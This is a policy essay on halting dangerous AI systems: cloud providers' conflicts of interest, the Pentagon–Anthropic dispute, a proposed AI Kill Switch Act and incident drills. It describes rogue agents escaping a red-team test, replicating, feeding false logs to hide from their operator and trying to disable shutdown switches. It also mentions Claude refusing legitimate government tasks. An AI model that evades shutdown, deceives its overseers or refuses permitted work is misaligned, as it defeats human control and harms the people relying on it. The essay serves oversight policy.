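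The early response to Covid-19 in Wuhan shows the risk of relying on this kind of power. On January 23, 2020, the authorities closed the city of 11 million people about eight hours after announcing that they would. But three weeks earlier, police had reprimanded a local doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease. The state acted fast once its leaders decided to, but they might have decided sooner if local officials had not suppressed information. The 2025 emergency plan forbids officials to delay, falsify or conceal reports, which suggests that the government recognizes the problem. An engineer who noticed a model behaving strangely might still hesitate to report it if the model belonged to a favored company or a state project.

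A government that can halt any system can also use that power against systems it merely dislikes. Chinese authorities already treat politically unwelcome content as a safety problem, and a company would struggle to challenge an order that used safety as a pretext. The government may also be reluctant to stop a system it considers vital to its military or economy. American officials have a similar conflict of interest, as the Defense Department showed when it defended xAI's data center. But American companies can refuse to work with the military, and others can sue.

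Washington acts as an outside check on Gulf systems that use American services, although it may use that power for its own interests. No foreign government has comparable power over a Chinese model that runs on Huawei chips and state-supplied electricity. If Beijing refused to halt such a model, other countries could block the model's traffic and shut down any copies on their own territory, but they would have to persuade China's leaders to stop the original.

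## Whether the companies would use the power well

American companies can refuse to work for their government, which makes them a check on it, but outsiders have few ways to check the companies. A provider might halt a dangerous model too late because doing so would lose it a large customer. It might also halt models too readily, because other people would bear most of the harm from a mistake.

### When a halt is worth its cost

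If halting a model would prevent a possible disaster, halting is worthwhile when the chance of the disaster exceeds the cost of halting divided by the harm the disaster would cause. If a halt costs society $100 million and the disaster would cause $10 billion of harm, the threshold is 1%. At a 5% chance of disaster, halting would prevent $500 million of harm on average, five times the cost.

Suppose a provider that considers only its own interests would lose $50 million by halting the model, mostly in legal claims, and would bear $500 million of the harm from a disaster. It would wait to halt the model until the chance of disaster reached 10%. Between 1% and 10%, it would leave the model running even though society would be better off without it.

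A law that shielded the provider from those claims could cause the opposite problem, making it act too readily. If the shield cut its loss from acting to $1 million, the provider would act at a 0.2% chance of disaster. At a 0.5% chance, society would pay $100 million to prevent an average of $50 million in harm, but the provider would still come out ahead. Its threshold would match society's only if it stood to lose $5 million.

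Applying the rule requires knowing the chance of disaster, but experts can look at the same safety test and disagree by a factor of ten or more, which could put one estimate above the threshold and another below it. The 1% threshold also holds only if the halt is certain to prevent the disaster. If the model runs on several clouds and one provider's halt has only a 50% chance of preventing it, the threshold doubles to 2%. A provider that expects its competitors to keep the model running therefore has less reason to stop it.

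A short pause to investigate may be worthwhile even when a long shutdown is not, because a disaster, unlike a pause, cannot be reversed. The rule also gives equal weight to a dollar of a cloud company's revenue and a dollar of harm to hospital patients.

False alarms do harm that appears only later. Nolan reports that after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such actions could discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government about their models. A private halt could have a similar effect, because a developer that expected its cloud provider to overreact to a worrying test result might stop sharing its results.

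### Amazon's interests in Anthropic

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a set of proposals from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes the largest cloud companies as suppliers, investors, customers and competitors of the businesses that use their clouds. Amazon, for example, had invested $8 billion in Anthropic as of September 2025. It also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, sells access to Claude through Bedrock and develops its own Nova models.

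| Amazon's role | Reason to delay halting Claude | Reason to halt it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | It could lose one of its largest customers | It might rent the chips to somebody else while they are scarce |
| Investor | Its stake could fall in value | A disaster could wipe out the stake |
| Reseller | It would lose sales of Claude on Bedrock | Its other customers might be harmed |
| Competitor | None | Some users might switch to Amazon's models |

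These interests can change the provider's threshold a lot. In the earlier example, suppose the halt would also reduce the value of the provider's stake in the developer by $40 million. Its total loss would be $90 million, so it would halt the model only if the chance of disaster was at least 18%. If it instead had no stake and its own AI business would gain $60 million from the halt, it would come out $10 million ahead by stopping even a perfectly safe model.

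Amazon warned officials about Fable before the June order, even though it stood to lose as Anthropic's supplier, investor and reseller. This is some evidence that it was sincerely worried rather than trying to sabotage a competitor, and there is no public evidence that it acted in bad faith. But Amazon told Fortune that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments about security risks, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed the danger against its own interests.

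The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the government for acting on a third party's claim without published criteria. It quoted a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". If companies also published their criteria for halting models, outsiders could check whether a cloud company judged a competitor's model more harshly than its own.

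Commercial ties have already affected who gets scarce chips. Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that one of the three largest cloud providers had given a startup lower priority so that it could serve a large AI partner. That case was about business, not safety, but a provider deciding whether to halt a model would have similar commercial ties.

### Starlink in Ukraine

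SpaceX, which now rents computing capacity to Anthropic, has already had to decide whether to restrict a service that a country depended on in wartime. Ukraine's military came to rely on Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. Musk refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

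Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage was already off and Musk had declined to turn it on. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region in September 2022, and that at least 100 terminals lost service. SpaceX disputed the report. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, acknowledged that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

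Chavez points out that SpaceX did not need a US order to impose its limits, because it controlled Starlink and set the terms. Crimea was less clear, because Musk has said US sanctions prevented SpaceX from activating Starlink there without the government's approval.

Musk had some reason to worry about escalation, and under the decision rule even a small chance of nuclear war could justify refusing the request. But Ukrainians bore most of the harm from the refusal and had no independent body to appeal to. No one outside SpaceX could make Musk explain how likely he thought escalation was.

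In June 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. Such a contract can give a government more say over when a company restricts a service. Chavez also suggests that customers should have enforceable rights to leave and take their data with them. Those rights help only if customers can switch to another provider. Ukraine had no comparable satellite network available, and a frontier developer could also lack an alternative.

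### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A customer may see danger in a vendor's control over its own product, even if the vendor wants that control for safety. This was central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

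On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of them by two votes to one. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile governments and other bad actors, but the majority held that the law did not require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the ruling's explanation that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

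The court noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The department was therefore unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deception and subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would count as a risk just for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considered unreasonable.

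A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, had reached the opposite result on August 27 under the other law. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Lin found that once the military had deployed Claude, Anthropic could not access it and had no technical means to enforce its usage policy there. The department had also given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were already in place.

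The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than on the law. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests and may have no control over it afterward. In one incident in the record, the commercial version of Claude refused a request while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using it in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem once it found out. The Washington court treated refusals as evidence that the military could not rely on Claude, whereas Lin saw nothing malicious in the CDC incident.

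The California ruling does not cancel the designation that the Washington court upheld. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed several rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

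If the Washington ruling stands, a cloud company or chipmaker that built an emergency off switch could count as a supply-chain risk, even if it meant to use the switch only to prevent a disaster. Before excluding the company, officials must by law find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, so they could instead negotiate a contract requiring advance notice of a halt. But a company that wanted defense work would still have a reason not to build the switch, or to promise never to halt government systems.

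Defenders of the designation have a reasonable concern about reliability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. A soldier who depends on a model in combat cannot wait for a contract dispute to end. Yet in June the same administration relied on Anthropic's control over its models to get two of them withdrawn. Officials seem to object mainly to a vendor deciding for itself when to withdraw a model, and less to its ability to do so.

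### The case for leaving the decision to companies

Companies usually know more about their own systems than officials do, and they can act faster. If a provider sees an agent on its machines breaking into a hospital's network, it can cut the agent off before a regulator has worked out what happened. In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei told officials that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, not on second-guessing military operations.

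Private discretion also spreads power, because if several companies can each refuse to run a dangerous system, no single official can force all of them to keep it running. A company that cuts off customers without good reason can lose business. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, so it could avoid Anthropic's limits by buying elsewhere.

That protection is much weaker for a developer that depends on one of the largest clouds. Ramzanali describes the obstacles to switching, which include retraining staff, rewriting software and paying fees to move data out. Providers also have a reputational reason to avoid halting a developer, because customers notice a wrongful suspension but nobody can see a disaster that a halt prevented. Companies left to their own judgment will therefore probably tend to act too late, except when they would gain from a competitor's trouble.

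### The case for equal treatment

Railroads and telephone companies once faced similar complaints about favoring some customers over others. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned discrimination by railroads, and the Communications Act of 1934 applied similar rules to telecommunications. Ramzanali proposes a version of these rules for the cloud and includes a sample bill.

The bill would ban cloud providers from discriminating among "similarly situated" users in access, price or quality of service, and from favoring their own businesses or companies they invest in. Providers would have to publish their policies on denying service. They could not use private information about customers' activity for business decisions unrelated to running or improving the cloud. Regulators could enforce the law, and an injured customer could sue for three times its losses.

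The best argument for applying such a rule to AI shutdowns is that a company would have to judge its own models by the same standard as everyone else's. If Google suspended Claude after a certain test result, it would struggle to justify keeping Gemini online after the same result. Publishing the standard would also give developers a chance to fix a problem before it led to a shutdown.

But the equal-treatment section has no explicit exception for safety. Ramzanali's summary limits the rule to customers seeking "lawful and reasonable use", but that phrase does not appear in the section. A provider could argue that a customer running a rogue agent is not in the same situation as one running a payroll system. That argument would be harder to make about a model that had failed a disputed safety test but harmed nobody. If the provider in the earlier example expected a lawsuit to cost it another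 $100 million, its threshold would rise from 10% to 30%. An equal-treatment law without a safety exception could therefore make providers wait even longer to act.

Ramzanali would also deal with conflicts of interest more directly, by banning companies that offer basic cloud services from owning businesses that make or sell AI models. Amazon would have to separate AWS from its AI business, and the two could not share directors or staff. AWS would then have no competing model to promote and no stake in Anthropic to protect. But it would still earn money from renting machines to Anthropic, and so have a reason to delay a halt.

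Separation could also create a new check on Google DeepMind, which no outside cloud company can currently cut off. If Google had to sell its cloud business and DeepMind then rented from the new owner, that owner could suspend DeepMind's service. But the proposals exempt companies that use only their own private computing, so Google might keep enough data centers that DeepMind wouldn't need to rent. Meta's in-house data centers would be exempt too.

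Some of Ramzanali's other proposals, which are mainly meant to increase competition and improve security in the cloud market, would make halting a model harder. The bill would require providers to help customers move their data without undue delay and at no charge. That would limit the damage from a wrongful suspension, but it could also help a developer move a dangerous model's weights to another cloud. Ramzanali also wants Congress to order the Commerce Department to finish its 2024 rule on checking foreign customers' identities, but without the part about reporting large AI training runs, which would have been the most useful part for finding a dangerous model.

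### The case for outside approval

A judge, regulator or independent panel could decide whether a halt was justified. The reviewer would not lose rent or gain customers from the decision, so it could use society's 1% threshold instead of the provider's 10%. It could also hear from the developer and from customers, such as hospitals, that would lose service.

The obvious problem with requiring approval before a shutdown is delay. Waiting makes little sense when an agent is visibly attacking a hospital and the provider has its own good evidence. Approval is more valuable when a model has harmed nobody and experts disagree about its tests. The provider then usually has more time, and its commercial interests are more likely to affect its judgment.

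A provider could also halt a model first and seek approval soon afterward, but it would have to restart the model if reviewers refused. Suppose a three-day halt would cost society $10 million instead of $100 million. If reviewers could reliably tell within that time whether the danger was real, and extend the halt if it was, the short halt would be worthwhile at about a 0.1% chance of disaster. Without a limit on repeat halts, a provider could keep a competitor offline by making a new accusation every few days.

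The Pentagon case shows how an exception for emergencies can weaken a review. The law that the Washington court considered normally requires officials to notify a company and let it respond before they exclude it, but they can delay both steps if there is an urgent national security need. The court was satisfied that Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterward. Judge Lin, who considered the other designation and the broader ban, found that the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping a hearing beforehand.

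Government reviewers can have conflicts of interest too, as the Defense Department's backing for xAI's data center showed. A panel with no stake in any developer would be more credible. To be useful in an emergency, it would need its own technical staff, access to developers' safety tests before anything went wrong, and someone on call at all hours.

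## Writing shutdown duties and protections into law

A panel that reviews shutdowns would need a law to give it authority. The same law could specify who must act, who may act and who pays. Legislators have three main tools. A safe harbor protects a provider from lawsuits when it halts a system in good faith. An emergency mandate lets officials order a halt. Standing duties require companies to prepare for a halt, much as electric utilities must prepare for blackouts.

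| Tool | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | A willing provider fears a lawsuit | An unwilling provider can still do nothing |
| Emergency mandate | A company refuses, or doubts its legal authority | Officials must know which company to order, and it must be able to comply |
| Standing duties | Nobody has tested the switch or knows whom to call | Nobody has to use the switch |

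The main proposal in Congress combines a mandate with a few standing duties. It has no safe harbor.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would put the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, in charge. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

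| Provision | Terms |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Incidents | Interference with a lawful shutdown; unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; concealment from monitoring or shutdown tools; loss of control |
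| Reporting | Within 15 days of learning of an incident |
| Emergency orders | Any proportionate action, once the department finds that an incident has occurred |
| Appeals | To the department within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days; to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Maximum penalties | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' summary, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill itself lets the department act only after an incident. Concealment and loss of control count as incidents even if they hurt nobody. An alarmingly high score on a biological weapons test would not qualify on its own.

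The bill also excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, so the department would still have trouble with the unreleased model, and the breach that prompted the bill might fall partly outside it.

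Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report, since an agent that started one new copy an hour could start 360 in that time. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also allows 15 days for most incidents, but only 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A federal law could split its deadline in the same way.

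A fine of $20 million a day would quickly ruin a company that barely met the revenue test, since it would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $41 million a day for computing alone, so it could afford to defy an order for a while if it thought the order was wrong. The department can impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, but the attorney general could also ask a court to make the company comply.

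An emergency order has no expiry date, and an appeal to the department does not suspend it. If the department misses its five-day deadline, the company loses the appeal. The bill offers no compensation for a mistaken shutdown and no protection from customers who sue.

As of late November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership.

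### Whether the act reaches clouds, chipmakers or utilities

The act would apply to a cloud company when it runs a model and offers it to others, but not when it only rents out chips. Amazon does the former when it sells access to Claude through Bedrock, so it would probably have to be able to stop the copies it runs if it earned at least $500 million a year from a covered model. When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, Anthropic operates the model, so the act would not require Amazon to be able to stop it. The act would not cover companies for making chips or supplying power, because neither involves operating or offering AI models.

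The department could change this, because the bill requires it to update the definition of a covered company every year. It might try to add compute providers, but they would probably argue in court that Congress meant to regulate only the businesses that offer AI models.

This gap would matter a great deal in the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe in the Brown white paper. In it, a mid-sized firm loses control of its hacking agent, which also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees from its victims.

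| Company | Could it stop the agent? | Would the act cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | No; it has no control over the adapted agent | Probably, because of its own service |
| Mid-sized firm | Perhaps, but the agent is feeding it false logs | Probably not; it is likely to earn too little |
| Data center operator | Yes | No |
| Utility | Not while the backup power lasts | No |
| Chip designer | No | No |

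The false logs would count as concealment, so the department could declare an incident. But it could send an order only to a covered company, which in this case is probably the original developer. Even if the developer withdrew its model from every lawful customer, the rogue agent would keep running. The AI Kill Switch Act would prepare developers to carry out a shutdown, but not the company that could stop this agent.

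### The computing-cluster rules in California's vetoed bill

A 2024 California bill, *SB 1047*, went further. It is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers, but it also covered anyone who operated a large computing cluster. According to a California Assembly analysis, these operators would have had to run "know your customer" checks and be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. The final text also applied the shutdown requirement to machines running a customer's models.

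These duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. The operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and keep records of who used the machines. The state attorney general could have asked for the records and sued over violations.

But the bill defined a computing cluster as machines that could together perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. One Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s, or perhaps half that at lower precision. Amazon's Project Rainier would have qualified, but the colocation operator in the Brown scenario almost certainly would not have. Its customer was also using too few chips to train a frontier model.

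Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later kept some duties for developers but dropped those for operators of computing clusters.

No bill pending in late 2026 seems to revive them. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties for developers in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast. States might still be free to regulate compute providers. Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), which might eventually supervise data centers. Other measures cover compute providers or chipmakers, but mainly to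 keep advanced chips away from China.

### What existing liability shields protect

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the nearest American model for a safe harbor. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes how it protects companies that share information about cyber threats and lets them monitor and defend their own systems. The act gives companies immunity from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing, but not the same immunity for defensive measures, which may not substantially harm another company's system without its consent. It also leaves existing contracts in force. A cloud provider could therefore with some confidence warn its competitors about a rogue agent, but the act would give it little protection if the agent's owner sued over a suspension.

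The protection is also unreliable. Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years and let it lapse on September 30, 2025. Companies then lost its protections against liability, antitrust claims and public disclosure of what they shared with the government, according to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025). Congress restored the act later that year, then extended it through September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

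The cyber threat-sharing law's protections are now days from expiring again. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps them in place until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A safe harbor for shutdowns should not depend on repeated renewals, because lawyers writing a provider's shutdown plan could not rely on the protection still being in force a year later.

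Banks have more durable legal protection. They must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, usually within 30 days, and federal law protects them from customers who sue over the reports. It also forbids them from telling the customer about a report. Banks have an incentive to report too much, since they risk a penalty for missing a crime and little for a false alarm. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. If compute providers had the same incentives, officials might receive far more warnings about odd AI behavior than they could investigate.

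Reporting a customer also does much less harm than cutting it off, so a liability shield for shutdowns needs stricter conditions than one for reporting. A provider might have to record its evidence before acting, halt no more than it reasonably needed to, preserve the data and notify an official within a day. The shield could leave the provider liable for a small fixed share of the customer's losses, to keep it from acting too readily.

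Under the banking rules, investigators can also ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open so that they can follow the money, and a law enacted in 2021 protects banks that agree. Officials tracing a rogue agent might similarly want its machines isolated from the internet but left on.

A good-faith requirement can help prevent a provider from using safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies that provide tools for blocking objectionable material. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), Enigma accused Malwarebytes, a rival security company, of labeling Enigma's programs a threat in order to take its customers. A federal appeals court held that the protection did not cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. A shutdown law could go further and require a provider with its own AI laboratory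 to show that it applied the same standard to its own models.

### Emergency powers over communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 already lets the president close radio stations during a proclaimed national emergency. To close "any facility or station for wire communication", the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war. Congress added the wire provision in 1942, and no president appears to have used it to shut down internet services.

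Government lawyers might argue that a data center connected to the internet is such a facility. They would have a harder time showing that an agent stealing consulting fees amounts to a threat of war. The section is still useful to drafters because it provides for compensation. An owner who rejects the government's offer can take 75% of the money and sue for the rest.

A proposed shutdown power can quickly attract suspicion. In 2010, senators proposed emergency authority to protect critical networks, and critics called it an internet kill switch. The sponsors' 2011 version expressly denied the president any power to shut down the internet, but neither version passed.

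A less famous procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303, covers shutdowns of mobile phone networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials cut phone service in tunnels in New York without much coordination. The government and phone companies then agreed on a process. A state or federal official requests a shutdown, and a national coordination center asks questions to test whether it is necessary. The center then confirms to the phone companies that the request is genuine. A similar process restores service.

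An AI version could give a data center's night manager a number to call to check whether an order is real. But the government has kept much of the phone procedure secret, and a federal appeals court allowed this in 2015. Secrecy may prevent abuse by attackers, but it also makes it harder for the public to judge whether officials would use the power properly. An AI law could publish the grounds for a halt and keep only the phone numbers and authentication codes secret.

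### European duties to keep cloud services running

The European Union already regulates cloud companies and data center operators much like providers of other essential services. Its NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires them to manage security risks and plan for crises. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The most important companies face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

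Financial regulators have more specific powers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025 they designated 19 critical technology suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Banks must plan how they would leave an important supplier. As a last resort, regulators can make a bank suspend its use of one.

These rules are meant to keep services running, so they do not require a cloud company to be able to halt a customer's AI system. They would still make a halt less damaging, since a bank that has practiced moving to another provider, for example, can cope better if its usual one goes offline. Legislators adding a shutdown duty would need to make clear that a provider does not break its duty to stay online by obeying a valid order.

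### How prepared officials thought they were

In 2025, RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, ran four two-hour exercises on a rogue AI emergency, with participants playing senior national security officials (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the first half, participants were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

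Participants in all four exercises wanted to shut down infected systems but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They thought officials had not done the planning needed to find, track and stop compromised equipment. Participants did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how to coordinate with the many companies that made and operated it. In one exercise, they worried that the agents would have compromised the phones and networks needed to organize a response.

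The right response also depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, participants favored preparing for a wider conflict. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's help to contain it. They thought doing both would be very hard, but they identified some steps that made sense in either case, including isolating data centers that might be compromised. A law could therefore let officials isolate a site before they knew who was behind an attack.

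The exercises are limited evidence about the government's real abilities. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and most participants in the third exercise were junior analysts. The scenario also focused on robots and infrastructure and was far more extreme than the Brown scenario. But when people with senior government experience cannot name a plan to use, it is reasonable to doubt that a good one exists. The AI Kill Switch Act would require voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, but it would not require the government and companies to practice together.

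### Drafting a law for the Brown scenario

If a shutdown law's trigger were based only on damage, officials might not be able to stop the Brown agent in time. If the agent took $200,000 from each of 300 organizations, the total would be $60 million, well below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. A better trigger would be continuing unauthorized access that the agent's owner had failed to stop within an hour. Officials could then act once a hospital produced reliable logs. Shutting down a model that had harmed nobody should require a separate trigger, with stronger evidence and normally a hearing first.

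Colgan and colleagues warn that people may not agree quickly enough that a system is out of control. The AI Kill Switch Act adds to that risk by requiring Homeland Security to consult two other agencies before it issues an order. During an active attack, the law could let the data center operator decide whether to shut the system down, with a safe harbor if it met set conditions. If the operator refused, one named official, with a deputy always on call, could order a halt. In the Brown scenario, the operator might act on the hospital's logs without waiting for a federal order.

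The power to order a halt should cover anyone who controls the machines, however small the company. One copy of the agent needs so few accelerators that, with a size threshold, it could avoid a halt by running at a small provider. Expensive ongoing duties could apply only to larger operators, such as those with at least 1,000 accelerators. Smaller operators would need only to keep an emergency contact and obey valid orders.

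An emergency order could expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. That would give investigators time to copy the agent's memory and disks and warn its victims. But if the machines came back on when the order expired, the agent could restart from the stored files. The law should keep the affected machines isolated until someone has removed the agent and canceled its credentials, and let a judge intervene if this takes too long.

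The hacking firm would have a weak claim to compensation while its agent was robbing people, but the operator's other customers might deserve some. Suppose the operator had to stop 1,000 servers to be sure of stopping one, because confidential computing hid what each was running. If each server rented for $400 a day, rent for the other 999 would come to about $1.2 million over three days, which a government fund could easily cover. Compensating customers for all their lost business would cost much more and might make officials hesitate to order a shutdown, so the fund would probably need a cap.

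Quick review would matter even in this fairly clear case, because companies hire hackers to test their defenses, and an authorized test can look like an attack. If the firm could show that the supposed victims had consented, a judge should be able to order its service restored within hours. The judge should also hear from the operator, because the firm's own logs might be false.

A drill could have exposed that problem before the emergency. The operator might have discovered that it couldn't match a customer's account to particular racks, or that its only evidence of a successful shutdown came from software the agent could alter. It could then have arranged to check the racks' power use independently. US grid rules offer a useful precedent, requiring that the generators that would restart the system after a blackout be tested at least every three years. Shutdown drills should happen more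 often, since AI equipment changes much faster.

Hospitals need protection both as the agent's victims and as possible customers of the data center it runs in. The operator should know in advance which racks support patient care and how to keep them on during a partial shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would make Homeland Security consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move users to a backup or an earlier version of a model. Such a fallback would help a hospital whose software used a halted model. In the Brown scenario, stopping only the agent's machines would avoid this problem because other customers could keep using the original model.

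### Abuse, hijacked switches and work moving abroad

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company they disliked. One commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warns that concentrating authority invites abuse, but spreading it too widely makes it useless in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves considerable room for abuse because it defines loss of control to include a system that changes its "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorization, even if the change causes no harm. Many widely used agents might do that, giving a hostile secretary an excuse to act. The secretary would have to report an order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

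This power would be narrower if the law allowed orders only after serious harm or on strong evidence that it was imminent, made them expire automatically, and banned orders meant to punish lawful speech or a refusal to sell to the government. Even with these limits, an official could misuse the power for three days, and losing a popular model for that long could be expensive. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the related problem of businesses that depend on a halted model. They would need a backup whether or not the order was justified.

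Attackers could also misuse the switch. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the required switches would cause disaster. The danger depends heavily on the design. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would order a company to shut down a model rather than shut it down themselves, so a hacker would have to break into each company separately or forge a convincing order. But the tools inside each company would still be attractive targets, especially if one account could stop every copy of a model that hospitals used.

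A rogue agent would instead try to disable the switch. Some RAND participants suggested building shutdown switches physically into equipment in case the equipment's software was compromised. For a data center, the law could require at least one shutdown method that someone on site can carry out by hand, and two people's approval for any remote command that affects more than a few racks.

Companies might also respond to strict rules by moving abroad. A frontier developer would find this difficult because its chips are in large data centers that took years to plan and connect to the grid. It would also need a country with spare electricity and access to American chips. If the duties mainly involved keeping records and testing a shutdown switch, complying would probably cost far less than moving.

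The firm in the Brown scenario could leave much more easily, since it might need only a few dozen accelerators and could rent them the same day from a foreign provider, where US data center rules would not apply. Matching rules in allied countries would reduce that risk, and European regulators already have the contacts and legal powers to start by regulating cloud companies. But anyone willing to pay could still rent from a small provider in a country without such rules.
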